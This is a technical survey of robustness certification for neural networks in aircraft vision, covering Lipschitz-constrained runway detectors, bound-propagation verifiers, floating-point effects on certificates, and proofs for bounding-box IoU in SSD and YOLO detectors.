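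LipSSD took about twice as long to train as SSD, which is much less time than adversarial training with many attack steps takes. The extra time comes from making the weights orthogonal again after each update, which does not take longer with larger batches. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) found that a constrained network that assigns a class to every pixel took 2.36 times as long as usual to train with batches of 30 images, but only 1.09 times as long with batches of 100. After training, the software can store the final weights as ordinary convolutions, so the constraint adds no computation in flight.

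### Combining the constraint with adversarial training

Lébé and colleagues also applied MTD adversarial training to SLipSSD on Pascal VOC, with the same training budget of 1 they used for the ordinary SSD. They then attacked both detectors with a budget of 5.

| mAP@50 on Pascal VOC | MTD training alone | MTD training with the Lipschitz constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 64.1 | 61.2 |
| Class-loss attack | 16.8 | 13.2 |
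| Box-loss attack | 33.3 | 31.9 |
| DAG attack | 15.1 | 20.3 |
| Fabrication attack | 32.6 | 36.2 |
| Vanishing attack | 33.1 | 34.7 |
| Mislabelling attack | 38.4 | 53.7 |

The combined detector did slightly worse against the class-loss and box-loss attacks, which it was trained on, and better against the four it had not been trained on. Lébé and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other. The evidence is weaker for runways, because the largest gain, 15.3 points, was against mislabelling, which cannot happen in a detector with one class. The gain against the vanishing attack was only 1.6 points. Adversarial training contributed most of the robustness, since SLipSSD without it scored 7.3 under the same vanishing attack.

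### What a certificate for a detector would need

LipSSD is not a certified detector, and Lébé and colleagues don't claim that it is. There is a known bound on how much its class scores can change when the image changes, but no such bound for its box head, the layers that output box coordinates. A small image change could therefore leave every score intact and still move the box by any distance. The team left the box head unconstrained because it is unclear how well constrained networks can learn to output continuous quantities. Brau and colleagues describe the same gap in the theory, since the proofs that such networks can approximate any Lipschitz function cover only a single output and a box requires four.

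The steps after the network also complicate certification. SSD proposes thousands of candidate boxes, discards those with low scores, and applies non-maximum suppression, which removes any box that overlaps a higher-scoring one too much. If two overlapping candidates score 0.81 and 0.80, a change of 0.02 in one score can swap their order and make the final box jump from one position to the other. A certificate would have to guarantee that the surviving box still matches the runway at the required IoU after such a jump.

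Massena and colleagues solved part of this problem for segmentation, where the output also consists of many linked decisions. They first compute a radius for each pixel from its margin. Treating the pixels separately would be too pessimistic, because an attacker has only one budget for all of them. If flipping pixel $i$ needs a change of at least $R_i$, then flipping a set of pixels requires

$$\sum_i R_i^2 \le \varepsilon^2$$

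Suppose four pixels have radii of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.20, and the budget is 0.10. Any one of the first three could flip on its own. The squares of the two smallest radii add up to 0.0089, which is within the squared budget of 0.01, but adding the third brings the total to 0.0189, so at most two pixels can flip together. The software sorts all the pixels by radius and counts how many fit, which takes very little time.

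The same argument could apply to a detector's candidate boxes, provided that $L$ covers all the scores together. To erase a runway, an attacker has to push every good candidate below the threshold. If there are ten, each with a radius of 0.1, the attacker must change the image by at least √(10 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.32. Creating a false runway is easier, because only one background candidate has to rise above the threshold. The certified radius would then be that of the least robust of thousands of candidates. Even with a complete proof about the scores, the surviving box's position would need a separate bound.

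On 1024 × 1024 street scenes, Massena and colleagues certified 81.8% pixel accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 and 77.3% at 0.17, in about a tenth of a second per image. These averages include poor results for small objects. For the class "person", the IoU was 47.4% on clean images, but the guaranteed minimum fell to 31.8% at a budget of 0.01 and to 3.8% at 0.1. Real attacks may do less damage, because the bound assumes that an attacker can produce any output change of the permitted size. But a distant runway is also small in the frame, and the attacks on the LARD detectors used a budget ten times as large as 0.1.

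Computing a certificate of accuracy requires the correct answer, which is not available in flight. Massena and colleagues therefore also define a stability certificate, which compares the altered output with the network's own prediction on the current image. A monitor could compute this certificate for each frame.

### Exact arithmetic and floating-point arithmetic

All these guarantees require a correct value of $L$. Power iteration, a common way to estimate a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. An error of 1% in each of 20 layers would inflate the radius by about 22%. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, used a method that approaches the true value from above and wrote their certifier in Dafny, a language that checks proofs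 about programs. They also found bugs in an earlier certifier. In one of their demonstrations, as Brau and colleagues recount, a model had certificates for 98.42% of its test images, yet attacks succeeded on more than 1.58% of them.

A correct proof can fail on a real computer because it uses exact arithmetic, while computers round the result of each operation. At 32-bit precision (float32), neighbouring numbers near one million are about 0.06 apart, so adding 0.02 to one million and then subtracting one million gives zero. Rounding can also make the outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed step, however close the inputs are, so the network as executed has no Lipschitz constant.

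In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether floating-point rounding breaks the verified certifier's certificates. On normally trained float32 networks for small images, he found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, a search of ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates. He then altered the weights to add one million to every value in the last hidden layer and cancel the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this left the certification unchanged. In float32, rounding errors grew by about six orders of magnitude, and 24 of 9,549 certified images of handwritten digits had a differently classified image within the certified radius. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 network broke 370 certificates, or 7.9%. An attacker would need access to the weights, so for an aircraft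 the risk lies in the supply chain.

Murray's corrected check subtracts two error terms from the margin, one for the original image and one for all the altered images:

$$\hat{M} - L_M\varepsilon - (E_{\text{original}} + E_{\text{altered}}) > 0$$

Here $\hat{M}$ is the computed margin, and $L_M$ is the most that the exact margin can change per unit change in the image. On handwritten digits, the certified share of images fell only from 95.7% to 95.5%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, and extra measurements with 64-bit arithmetic raised it to 33.0%.

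The large loss on CIFAR-10 is a bad sign for runway images. Murray attributes it to the ratio of the image's norm to the budget, because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. This ratio is about 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for a character-recognition task, where a network of the same design lost only 1.2 points. For a mid-grey colour frame of 1024 × 1024 pixels and a budget of 1.0, it is about 890. His check also applies only to activations that process each value separately, which excludes GroupSort. His experiments used fully connected networks, not convolutional ones.

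Lower precision makes the problem much worse. Onboard accelerators often run networks at 16 or 8 bits to save power and time. At 16-bit floating point, Murray found false certificates for normally trained networks at radii of up to 0.009, close to the smallest budget in the segmentation results, and his corrected check certified no images. His error bounds become useless once a layer adds up 2,048 or more products at that precision. A 3 × 3 convolution over 512 channels, which is standard in LipSSD's type of backbone, adds up 4,608. Many accelerators multiply at 16 bits but add at 32, which reduces the error, but Murray leaves that case to future work. A certificate computed for a detector at 32 bits therefore does not cover the same detector after it is converted to 16 or 8 bits for the aircraft.

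## Proofs for classifiers and position estimators

A Lipschitz constant must hold for every possible image, so the bounds it gives for an ordinary network are far too loose. A verifier that handles only one image and its permitted alterations can reach much tighter bounds. Across that small set of images, many neurons stay on and many others stay off, which makes much of the network's behavior simple.

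### Bound propagation on a tiny network

Suppose a network has two input pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and one ReLU neuron. The neuron computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, and the output is $y = x_1 - h$. Both pixels are 0.5 in the original image and the perturbation budget is 0.1, so each can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The goal is to find the lowest possible value of $y$.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries ranges through the network one operation at a time:

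1. The weights give $x_1 - x_2$, which is smallest at 0.4 − 0.6 and largest at 0.6 − 0.4. Its range is −0.2 to 0.2.
2. The ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so $h$ ranges from 0 to 0.2.
3. The output subtracts $h$ from $x_1$. Its smallest value is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and its largest is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6.

The lower bound of 0.2 is valid but too low. To reach it, $x_1$ would have to be 0.4 while $h$ is 0.2, but $h$ is 0.2 only when $x_1$ is 0.6. The intervals don't capture that both quantities depend on the same pixel. In a deep network this error recurs at every layer, and the ranges can soon become too wide to prove anything.

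CROWN keeps that dependence by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of constants. If a ReLU's input $z$ runs from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, its output never rises above the line that joins the two ends of the curve:

$$h \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

Here that line is $0.5z + 0.1$. Putting $z = x_1 - x_2$ into the output gives

$$y \ge x_1 - 0.5(x_1 - x_2) - 0.1 = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 0.1 \ge 0.3$$

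The bound is tighter because half of $x_1$ cancels before we substitute any numbers. A second line bounds the neuron from below, and the line's slope can be anything from 0 to 1. A refinement called α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to find the slopes that give the best final bound.

### Splitting into cases

The true minimum is 0.4, because this network outputs the darker pixel. Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by treating the neuron's two states separately, so neither needs an approximation. If the neuron is off, $h = 0$ and $y = x_1$, which is at least 0.4. If it is on, $h = x_1 - x_2$ and $y = x_2$, which is also at least 0.4.

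| Property | IBP alone | CROWN alone | With branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y \ge 0.25$ | Unknown | Proved | Proved |
| $y \ge 0.35$ | Unknown | Unknown | Proved |
| $y \ge 0.45$ | Unknown | Unknown | Refuted by the image (0.4, 0.5) |

"Unknown" means only that the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample. Papers often write UNSAT for "proved" and SAT for "refuted", because the verifier searches for a counterexample and UNSAT means none exists. A complete verifier would settle every query given unlimited time.

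In a larger network, the software splits one undecided neuron, recomputes the bounds for both cases, drops any case that now satisfies the property, and splits again. At worst, 30 undecided neurons produce more than a billion cases.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much splitting helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, attacked each network with PGD, then tried CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, and proved 544 properties. The winner, α,β-CROWN, adds branch and bound to the same kind of bounds and proved 1,982. The gap somewhat overstates the benefit of splitting, because several benchmarks leave out properties that plain CROWN can prove.

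### An Airbus classifier for taxiing

In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues from Airbus and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem used these methods on a prototype that recognises objects seen from a taxiing aircraft. They took greyscale crops of 224 × 224 pixels from video that Airbus had recorded on 400 flights, and shrank them to 32 × 32. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs and four classes: aircraft, vehicle, person and no object. It classifies 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, or 85.3%.

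On those 1,145 images, the team ran the open-source verifier Marabou against three kinds of change. Noise alters each pixel independently by up to ε. Brightness adds the same value, up to β in either direction, to every pixel. Contrast multiplies each pixel's distance from a fixed mean μ by a factor $c$:

$$x_i \to \mu + c\,(x_i - \mu), \qquad |c - 1| \le \gamma$$

The team handled brightness and contrast by adding a layer in front of the network, with one input for $b$ or $c$. Verification then involves one uncertain number instead of 1,024.

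| Change | Proved | Refuted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, ε = 0.05 | 235 (21%) | 325 (30%) | 537 (49%) |
| Noise, ε = 0.1 | 14 (1%) | 829 (76%) | 254 (23%) |
| Brightness, β = 0.1 | 1,073 (98%) | 24 (2%) | 0 |
| Brightness, β = 0.5 | 958 (87%) | 139 (13%) | 0 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.1 | 1,103 (96%) | 42 (4%) | 0 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.5 | 839 (73%) | 306 (27%) | 0 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.9 | 241 (21%) | 901 (79%) | 3 (0.3%) |

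The noise and brightness rows cover 1,097 images, because the other 48 exceeded a limit of 80 hours per image.

The network is far more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. This is partly due to the definitions, since noise of 0.05 includes a uniform shift of 0.05, so the network can never do better against noise than against a brightness shift of the same size. But it does much better even when the brightness shift is ten times as large as the noise. Elboher and colleagues find this reassuring, because outdoor lighting is hard to predict, whereas engineers can reduce some camera noise. However, the brightness formula doesn't cap pixel values. A shift of 0.5 turns a pixel of 0.8 into 1.3, while a real sensor would stop at 1 and lose detail, so the proofs don't cover overexposure.

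A noise budget of 0.05 is large, at about 13 grey levels. If the shrinking step averages blocks of 7 × 7 pixels, the noise proofs also hold for noise added to the original crop, because averaging 49 changes of at most 0.05 cannot produce a change larger than 0.05. The averaging would also reduce ordinary sensor noise, which varies independently from pixel to pixel, to about a seventh of its original strength.

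The team also tested noise and brightness together, on a grid of five noise levels and six brightness levels for each image. With noise of 0.05 and a brightness shift of up to 0.5, the number of proved images fell from 235 to 52.

Running all 30 combinations for every image would have been slow, since the time limit for one query was more than six hours. The team reduced the work by using monotonicity: a counterexample at one level of noise or brightness also holds at any higher level, and a proof also covers every lower level. The search starts with the highest noise and the lowest brightness. After a refutation, it moves to less noise, because every greater brightness at that noise level is also refuted. After a proof, it moves to more brightness, because every lower noise level at that brightness is also proved. The search therefore follows the boundary between proved and refuted combinations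 instead of testing the whole grid. It took 13,231 verifier calls and supplied 59% of the answers without a call. For contrast changes, which have a single parameter, a binary search saved 62% of the calls.

### Position estimates from TinyTaxiNet

Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, generated 100 robustness queries about the offset estimates of each of two small taxiing networks called TinyTaxiNet. One network takes a 2,048-pixel greyscale image and has 128 ReLUs, and the other takes 128 pixels and has 176 ReLUs. The queries used random training images, with pixel changes of up to 0.004, 0.008 or 0.016 (about one, two or four grey levels) and offset tolerances of 3 m or 9 m.

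With eight processor cores and an hour per query, Marabou's best setting proved 149 of the 200, refuted 35 and left 16 undecided. Splitting the problem on ReLUs proved 147 even without the other improvements. Splitting the ranges of individual pixels proved only 110, because halving the range of one pixel out of hundreds barely tightens the bounds.

The figure of 149 reflects the verifier more than the networks, because Wu and colleagues chose budgets and tolerances that would make most of the properties provable. The tolerances are loose, at two and six times Boeing's limit of 1.5 m. Each query also checks for errors in only one direction, so a full guarantee would need a second query for the other. The 35 refutations are more informative. In each, a change of at most four grey levels pushed the estimate at least 3 m past its expected value.

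### Searching for a sequence of bad frames

A proof about one frame doesn't show whether the aircraft stays on the taxiway, because the effect of an error depends on how long it lasts. If the offset estimate is always 3 m too far left, a proportional controller steers right until the estimate is zero, and the aircraft settles 3 m right of the centreline. The same error in a single frame moves the aircraft much less.

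Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search directly for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure, treating smaller disturbances as more likely. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, a simulated Cessna taxied at 5 m/s, receiving one image per second, and failed if it strayed more than 10 m from the centreline. Choosing 128 pixel changes at every step would make the search intractable, so the reinforcement learner chose only a direction and a maximum pixel change. Marabou then found which image disturbance within that limit moved the rudder command furthest in the chosen direction.

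Without disturbances, the controller's average offset after 20 seconds was 0.29 m over 400 runs, and the largest was about 1 m. The search found no failure with a maximum pixel change of 0.027, but at 0.028, about seven grey levels, it found disturbances that steered the aircraft off in 26 steps. At 0.04, pushing left in every frame was enough to cause a failure. At 0.035, a constant push was too weak, but the search found a sequence that turned the aircraft right and then sharply left. Random noise of the same size never moved the aircraft beyond 5 m, even when the most damaging of 5,000 samples was chosen at each step.

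The sequences also exposed a specific weakness. The disturbances darkened the lines along the taxiway's edges, and the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between its painted dashes. From starting points where the aircraft crossed on a dash instead, the same strategy failed to push it off the taxiway. An engineer could respond by adding training images of those gaps, but could not identify that fix from the number of proved queries alone.

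The tree search found no failures at a budget of 0.027, but this does not prove that none exist. It began from a single position near the centreline, and a search from another position might find a failure at a lower budget. A proof that no sequence causes a failure needs a model of the image the camera would capture from each position, which Katz and colleagues later built with a generative network.

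### Two Boeing systems

*Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) analysed a Boeing classifier that takes much larger images, 255 × 255 pixels in colour, and has roughly 100,000 neurons. The classifier recognises vehicles and people, and reports anything else as a novel object. Its thresholds gave a false-alarm rate of 20% and an overall error rate of 30%.

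The team used Venus, a complete verifier that gives each ReLU an on/off variable and passes the whole problem to an optimisation program. At first Venus ran out of memory or time before it had finished encoding the problem. The team fixed this by using the fact that each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few neurons in the previous layer. They then tested 20 correctly classified images, allowing two hours for each query.

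| ℓ∞ budget | In grey levels | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.03 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The grey-level column assumes pixels scaled from 0 to 1. On that scale, every proved budget is smaller than one grey level, so no other 8-bit image lies inside the proved set. The proofs could cover tiny numerical differences in later processing, but not a change in what the camera records. In one counterexample, at a budget of 0.01, the network classified a vehicle as a novel object, which is a fairly mild failure because the system still flags that something is there.

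The other system predicts collisions during landings at airports without a control tower. It uses no camera, only eight numbers giving the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and an intruder. If the predicted probability exceeds 0.75, the aircraft abandons the landing. Venus settled every query in less than a second. For all 50 safe situations tested, it proved that changes of up to 1.5 in every input never triggered a false alarm. Of 50 collision situations, it proved that the system would still raise the alarm in 48 with changes of up to 0.05, and in 45 with changes of up to 1.5.

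Some of those counterexamples may not be errors. When the team altered one input at a time, altering the intruder's speed changed the verdict most often. A slower intruder might miss the aircraft, in which case a lower collision probability is correct. This problem mostly doesn't arise with image classifiers, because a change of two grey levels doesn't affect whether an image shows a vehicle.

### What current verifiers handle

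These studies date from 2020 to 2024 and used the verifiers and computers of their time. Their proofs and counterexamples remain valid, so only the unknown results can change. For the Airbus classifier at a noise level of 0.05, between 21% and 70% of the 1,097 images are robust, and a better verifier could narrow that range.

The yearly verification competitions show how much the tools have improved. Their largest network by parameter count is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. It was in the optional "extended" track of the 2025 contest, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and moved to the regular track in 2026. The largest by image size comes from Collins Aerospace and has 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs, enough for a 640 × 640 colour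 image, while a LARD 2.0 frame has 3.1 million input values.

These sizes give little indication of the budgets that a verifier can prove. Some VGGNet16 queries let a single pixel change, while others let all 150,528 input values change. The total scores imply that α,β-CROWN settled at least one query on each of the two networks, but they do not show whether it found proofs or counterexamples. Time is also a limit, since the 18 VGGNet16 queries had six hours in total, an average of 20 minutes each. At that rate, checking all 720 frames of a two-minute approach could take ten days. The vision transformers in the contest are also tiny, with two or three layers, whereas the federated LARD study used one with 307 million parameters.

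Training a network to be easier to verify helps, but some queries remain hard. Ladner and colleagues include six image classifiers whose training penalised loose bounds. With 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% of 60,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 2/255, the narrower of two networks had a certified accuracy of 66.0%, with 6.6% of queries unsettled. The wider network was slightly more accurate on clean images but had a certified accuracy of only 60.3%, with 14.3% unsettled. Because of these unsettled queries, the wider network might still be the more robust of the two.

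Verifiers also contain bugs. The contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one, yet in 2026 NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN had one. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is harder to check. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

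## Proofs for bounding boxes around a runway

A tolerance on a position estimate limits a single number. A bounding box has four coordinates, and the usual measure of its quality, the IoU with the true box, depends on all of them at once. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, a study from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, set out to prove the property

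$$\min_{x' \in \Omega(x)} \mathrm{IoU}\big(b(x'),\,g\big) \ge t$$

Here Ω(x) is the set of allowed alterations of the image $x$, $b(x')$ is the detector's top-scoring box on an altered image, $g$ is the true box, and $t$ is a threshold, usually 0.5. *Detection as Regression* (2020) had already used the worst-case IoU to decide whether a box counts as certified, but it got its bounds from randomized smoothing instead of a deterministic verifier.

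The proofs keep the true box fixed while the image changes. This is reasonable for noise or brightness changes, which don't move the runway. But as Rossetti (2026) points out in the blog post *VerifIoU*, it is wrong when the camera rotates or shifts, because the true box then moves too.

Cohen and colleagues posted their method in January 2024 as IBP IoU and published it in 2025 as VerifIoU. The figures below come from the 2024 version.

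### An exact bound on IoU

VerifIoU starts with ordinary bound propagation through the detector, which gives a range for each of the four coordinates. A separate calculation then finds the lowest IoU that any box within those ranges can have.

This calculation is awkward because the IoU formula contains products, minima, maxima and a division. It is neither convex nor made of straight pieces, so a verifier built for linear properties can't handle it directly. Interval arithmetic can, but the result is loose. Suppose the true box runs from 10 to 20 both horizontally and vertically, and the verifier has shown that every predicted edge is within one pixel of the truth. Interval arithmetic treats each quantity separately:

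- The predicted box is 8 to 12 pixels wide and high, so its area is 64 to 144.
- The overlap is 8 to 10 pixels wide and high, so its area is 64 to 100.
- The union is the two boxes' areas minus the overlap, so it is at most 100 + 144 − 64 = 180.

The lower bound on the IoU is then 64/180, or 0.36, which is too low to certify the box at a threshold of 0.5. But no box in the range has an IoU that low, because the bound combines the smallest possible box's overlap of 64 with the largest possible box's area of 144.

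The exact bound comes from moving one edge of the predicted box at a time. If the left edge lies to the left of the true box, moving it right shrinks the union without changing the overlap, so the IoU rises. Once the edge is inside the true box, moving it further right shrinks the overlap. The union may shrink too, if the predicted box extends above or below the true one, but always by a smaller proportion, so the IoU falls. The other three edges behave the same way, and as long as the boxes overlap, the direction of the change doesn't depend on where the other edges are.

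The IoU therefore rises as each coordinate nears its true value. Its minimum must lie at a corner of the set of ranges, where every coordinate is at one end of its own range. With four coordinates there are 2⁴ = 16 corners to check. These are four of them:

| Predicted box | Overlap | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edges moved inward (8 × 8) | 64 | 100 | 0.64 |
| All edges moved outward (12 × 12) | 100 | 144 | 0.69 |
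| Whole box shifted diagonally (10 × 10) | 81 | 119 | 0.68 |
| Narrower and taller (8 × 12) | 80 | 116 | 0.69 |

The other corners give values between 0.64 and 0.70, so the exact minimum is 0.64 and the box is certified. If the ranges of the left and right edges overlap, however, the predicted box could collapse to zero width, so the lower bound is 0.

The bound is exact for the four ranges but not for the images. A change in brightness might always move the left and right edges in the same direction, and then the shrunken box in the first row would never occur. A box that misses the threshold is therefore undecided. Cohen and colleagues did not search for counterexamples to settle such cases.

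### Certified boxes at one airport

The runway test used 40 synthetic LARD images of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, taken 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles from the runway and shrunk to 256 × 256 pixels. The true boxes cover only 70 to 706 pixels. The network has three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and it outputs only the four coordinates of one box. There are no competing boxes or confidence scores, so that box is automatically the top-ranked one.

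The table gives the share of boxes certified at a threshold of 0.5, using coordinate ranges from CROWN. A contrast change here multiplies every pixel by the same factor, and the budget is presumably how far that factor can be from 1.

| Change | Budget | Certified with the exact IoU bound | Certified with interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (ℓ∞) | 0.0004 | 97.2% | 25.0% |
| Noise (ℓ∞) | 0.0006 | 75.0% | 2.8% |
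| Noise (ℓ∞) | 0.0008 | 27.8% | 0% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 94.4% | 77.8% |
| Brightness | 0.006 | 86.1% | 38.9% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 66.7% | 11.1% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 82.5% | 69.1% |
| Contrast | 0.02 | 58.8% | 32.0% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 38.1% | 13.4% |

The noise and brightness percentages fit a total of 36 boxes rather than 40 (97.2% is 35 of 36), so each box accounts for almost three percentage points. The contrast percentages fit a total of 97 boxes, so those rows may come from a different set of images.

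The exact bound makes a large difference and adds almost nothing to the computing time, nearly all of which goes into the coordinate ranges. But it needs tight ranges. When Cohen and colleagues replaced CROWN with CROWN-IBP, a faster hybrid that gives looser ranges, the certified share at the smallest noise budget fell from 97.2% to 8.3%. With plain IBP, they could not certify any boxes.

The largest noise budget in the table is about a fifth of a grey level, so the noise proofs, like those for the Boeing classifier, cover no 8-bit image except the original. The brightness budgets reach about two grey levels, a change that a camera could record.

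Certified stability also depends on distance. Along one simulated approach, with a brightness budget of 0.002, the guaranteed IoU dropped to 0.34 when the aircraft was far from the runway. All the boxes in the main test were certified at that budget, so this frame was presumably not among them. Cohen and colleagues call the drop a design flaw in their network, though loose bounds may explain part of it.

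Some loss at long range follows from the geometry of IoU. If every edge of a 7 × 10 pixel runway box, near the small end of the test set, moves inward by one pixel, the box shrinks to 5 × 8 and the IoU is 0.57. At 1.5 pixels, the IoU is 0.40 and the box fails. For a box of 20 × 35 pixels, the same 1.5-pixel error leaves an IoU of 0.78. A detector whose error in pixels stayed constant through the approach would therefore fail at long range and pass close in.

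### Detectors that adjust preset boxes

Real detectors rarely output four coordinates directly. SSD and many versions of YOLO (You Only Look Once, a widely used family of fast detectors) start from a fixed grid of preset candidates called anchor boxes. For each anchor, the network outputs a score and four offsets, which say how far to move the box's centre and how much to stretch its width and height. In SSD, for instance, the horizontal centre $c$ and width $w$ are

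$$c = p_c + 0.1\,o_c\,p_w \qquad\qquad w = p_w\,e^{0.2\,o_w}$$

where $p_c$ and $p_w$ are the anchor's centre and width, $o_c$ and $o_w$ are the network's offsets, and 0.1 and 0.2 are typical values of two preset constants.

*IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) gave the first deterministic robustness proofs for detectors of this kind. The team, from Imperial College London and the company Safe Intelligence, built the method into the verifier Venus.

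Converting the ranges of the offsets into ranges for the corners, and then using the exact bound of VerifIoU, loses information because the left edge, $c - w/2$, and the right edge, $c + w/2$, depend on the same centre. In the earlier example, the true box runs from 10 to 20. If the offsets put the predicted centre between 14 and 16 and the width between 9 and 11, with the same ranges vertically, the left edge lies between 8.5 and 11.5 and the right edge between 18.5 and 21.5. Treated as independent, these edges allow a box only 7 pixels wide and high, so the guaranteed IoU is 0.49. But the offsets never allow a width below 9, and the worst possible box is 9 pixels wide and high with its centre one pixel off in each direction. Its IoU is 0.66, so a bound computed directly from the offsets can certify the box at a threshold of 0.5, while the corner bound cannot.

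IoUCert keeps the connection between the edges by writing the limits on centre and width as limits on the edges $z_0$ (left) and $z_2$ (right):

$$2c_{\min} \le z_0 + z_2 \le 2c_{\max} \qquad\qquad w_{\min} \le z_2 - z_0 \le w_{\max}$$

This rewriting is valid because every offset corresponds to exactly one centre or width. On a plot of $z_0$ against $z_2$, the permitted boxes form a tilted rectangle, so checking the ends of each coordinate's range is no longer enough. Brückner and colleagues show that the highest and lowest IoU must occur among 13 points: the four corners of the rectangle, up to eight points where its sides cross the true position of an edge, and the point where both edges are correct. The vertical direction has another 13, giving 169 combinations. The software discards any that break the limits and computes the IoU of the rest.

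The verifier also has to work out which boxes the detector could choose, because altering an image can change how the scores rank. Suppose it bounds one box's score between 0.5 and 0.9, another's between 0.7 and 0.8, and a third's between 0.3 and 0.6. Either of the first two could have the highest score. The third cannot, because its maximum of 0.6 is below the second box's minimum of 0.7. IoUCert keeps every box that could win and declares the image robust only if all of them overlap the runway well enough, score above the detection threshold and have the correct class. If they all fail, the image is not robust. In mixed cases, Venus uses branch and bound.

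### Proofs for SSD and YOLO

Brückner and colleagues used LARD to train an SSD with 11.3 million parameters and two small YOLOv3 networks with 8.7 million each. For each network, they tested 50 images chosen at random from those it detected correctly, with an IoU threshold of 0.5. The table covers the two networks that take 128 × 128 images. Each entry gives the number of images proved robust out of 50 and the mean time per image.

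| Change | Budget | SSD | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.01 | 48 (29 s) | 50 (10 s) |
| Brightness | 0.1 | 40 (731 s) | 50 (191 s) |
| Brightness | 0.3 | 9 (458 s) | 42 (381 s) |
| Brightness | 0.5 | 0 (222 s) | 40 (593 s) |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 49 (24 s) | 50 (10 s) |
| Contrast | 0.1 | 42 (359 s) | 50 (168 s) |
| Contrast | 0.3 | 30 (886 s) | 43 (350 s) |
| Contrast | 0.5 | 14 (743 s) | 40 (429 s) |

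The verifier proved or refuted robustness for every image except three SSD images, which timed out at a brightness budget of 0.5. Nearly every image it failed to prove is therefore known not to be robust, unlike in the Reykjavík results. YOLOv3 also withstood motion blur well. At the largest blur setting, Venus proved robustness for 44 to 49 of the 50 images, depending on the direction of the blur.

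(The third design, a simplified YOLOv2, detects objects in Pascal VOC photographs, not runways. Venus proved 47 of 50 images at a brightness budget of 0.1, in 24 seconds on average.)

In one counterexample, the IoU of a YOLOv3 network's bounding box fell from 0.89 on a clean runway image to 0.11 on the altered version.

These budgets are not directly comparable with those of Cohen and colleagues, which look far smaller, because none of the runway proofs in *IoUCert* covers independent noise on each pixel. On a 128 × 128 colour image, such noise means 49,152 uncertain numbers instead of one. On a smaller YOLOv3 that takes 64 × 64 images, Venus proved 28 of 50 images robust to a brightness shift of 1.0. If that number is on the usual scale from 0 to 1, a real frame would be completely white at the top of this range, so the proofs almost certainly leave out clipping, as those for the Airbus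 taxiing classifier did.

Much of the progress did not come from the new IoU bound. Brückner and colleagues also ran their verifier with the earlier bound from VerifIoU. The new bound was more than 50% tighter, but the total time hardly changed. For SSD at a brightness budget of 0.1, it was 731 seconds with the new bound and 739 with the old. This is because branch and bound splits neurons, which narrows the ranges until either bound is tight enough to give an answer. The looser bound needs more splits, but it is quicker to compute, which makes up for them.

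The choice of pooling mattered far more. Detectors normally shrink their feature maps with max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each block, but a verifier can only approximate this operation. The team replaced it with average pooling, which is linear and needs no approximation. On the 64 × 64 network, this lowered mAP@50 only from 86.9 to 86.6. At a brightness budget of 0.3, the verifier verified all 50 images in an average of 56 seconds each. With max pooling, it verified 15, and 33 timed out after half an hour. A designer who wants provable behaviour might therefore do better to change the network than to wait for a better verifier, although average pooling might reduce accuracy more in a larger detector.

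Several limits remain:

- Even 50 successes out of 50 leave room for failures. At 95% confidence, they show only that the robust share of correctly detected images is above about 94%.
- Shrinking a LARD image from 2448 × 2648 pixels to 128 × 128 makes everything about 20 times smaller, so a runway 100 pixels wide becomes 5 pixels wide. For the 64 × 64 network, the team first cropped the images so that the runway was at least 10 pixels in size. In flight, finding where to crop is the detector's job.
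- The method assumes one object per image. It doesn't handle the way non-maximum suppression makes boxes compete, or an airport with two parallel runways.
- Newer YOLO designs contain attention layers or do without anchors, and current verifiers still struggle with both.

Checking is also slow. At 191 seconds per image, proving robustness to one kind of brightness change for the 720 frames of a two-minute approach would take about 38 hours.

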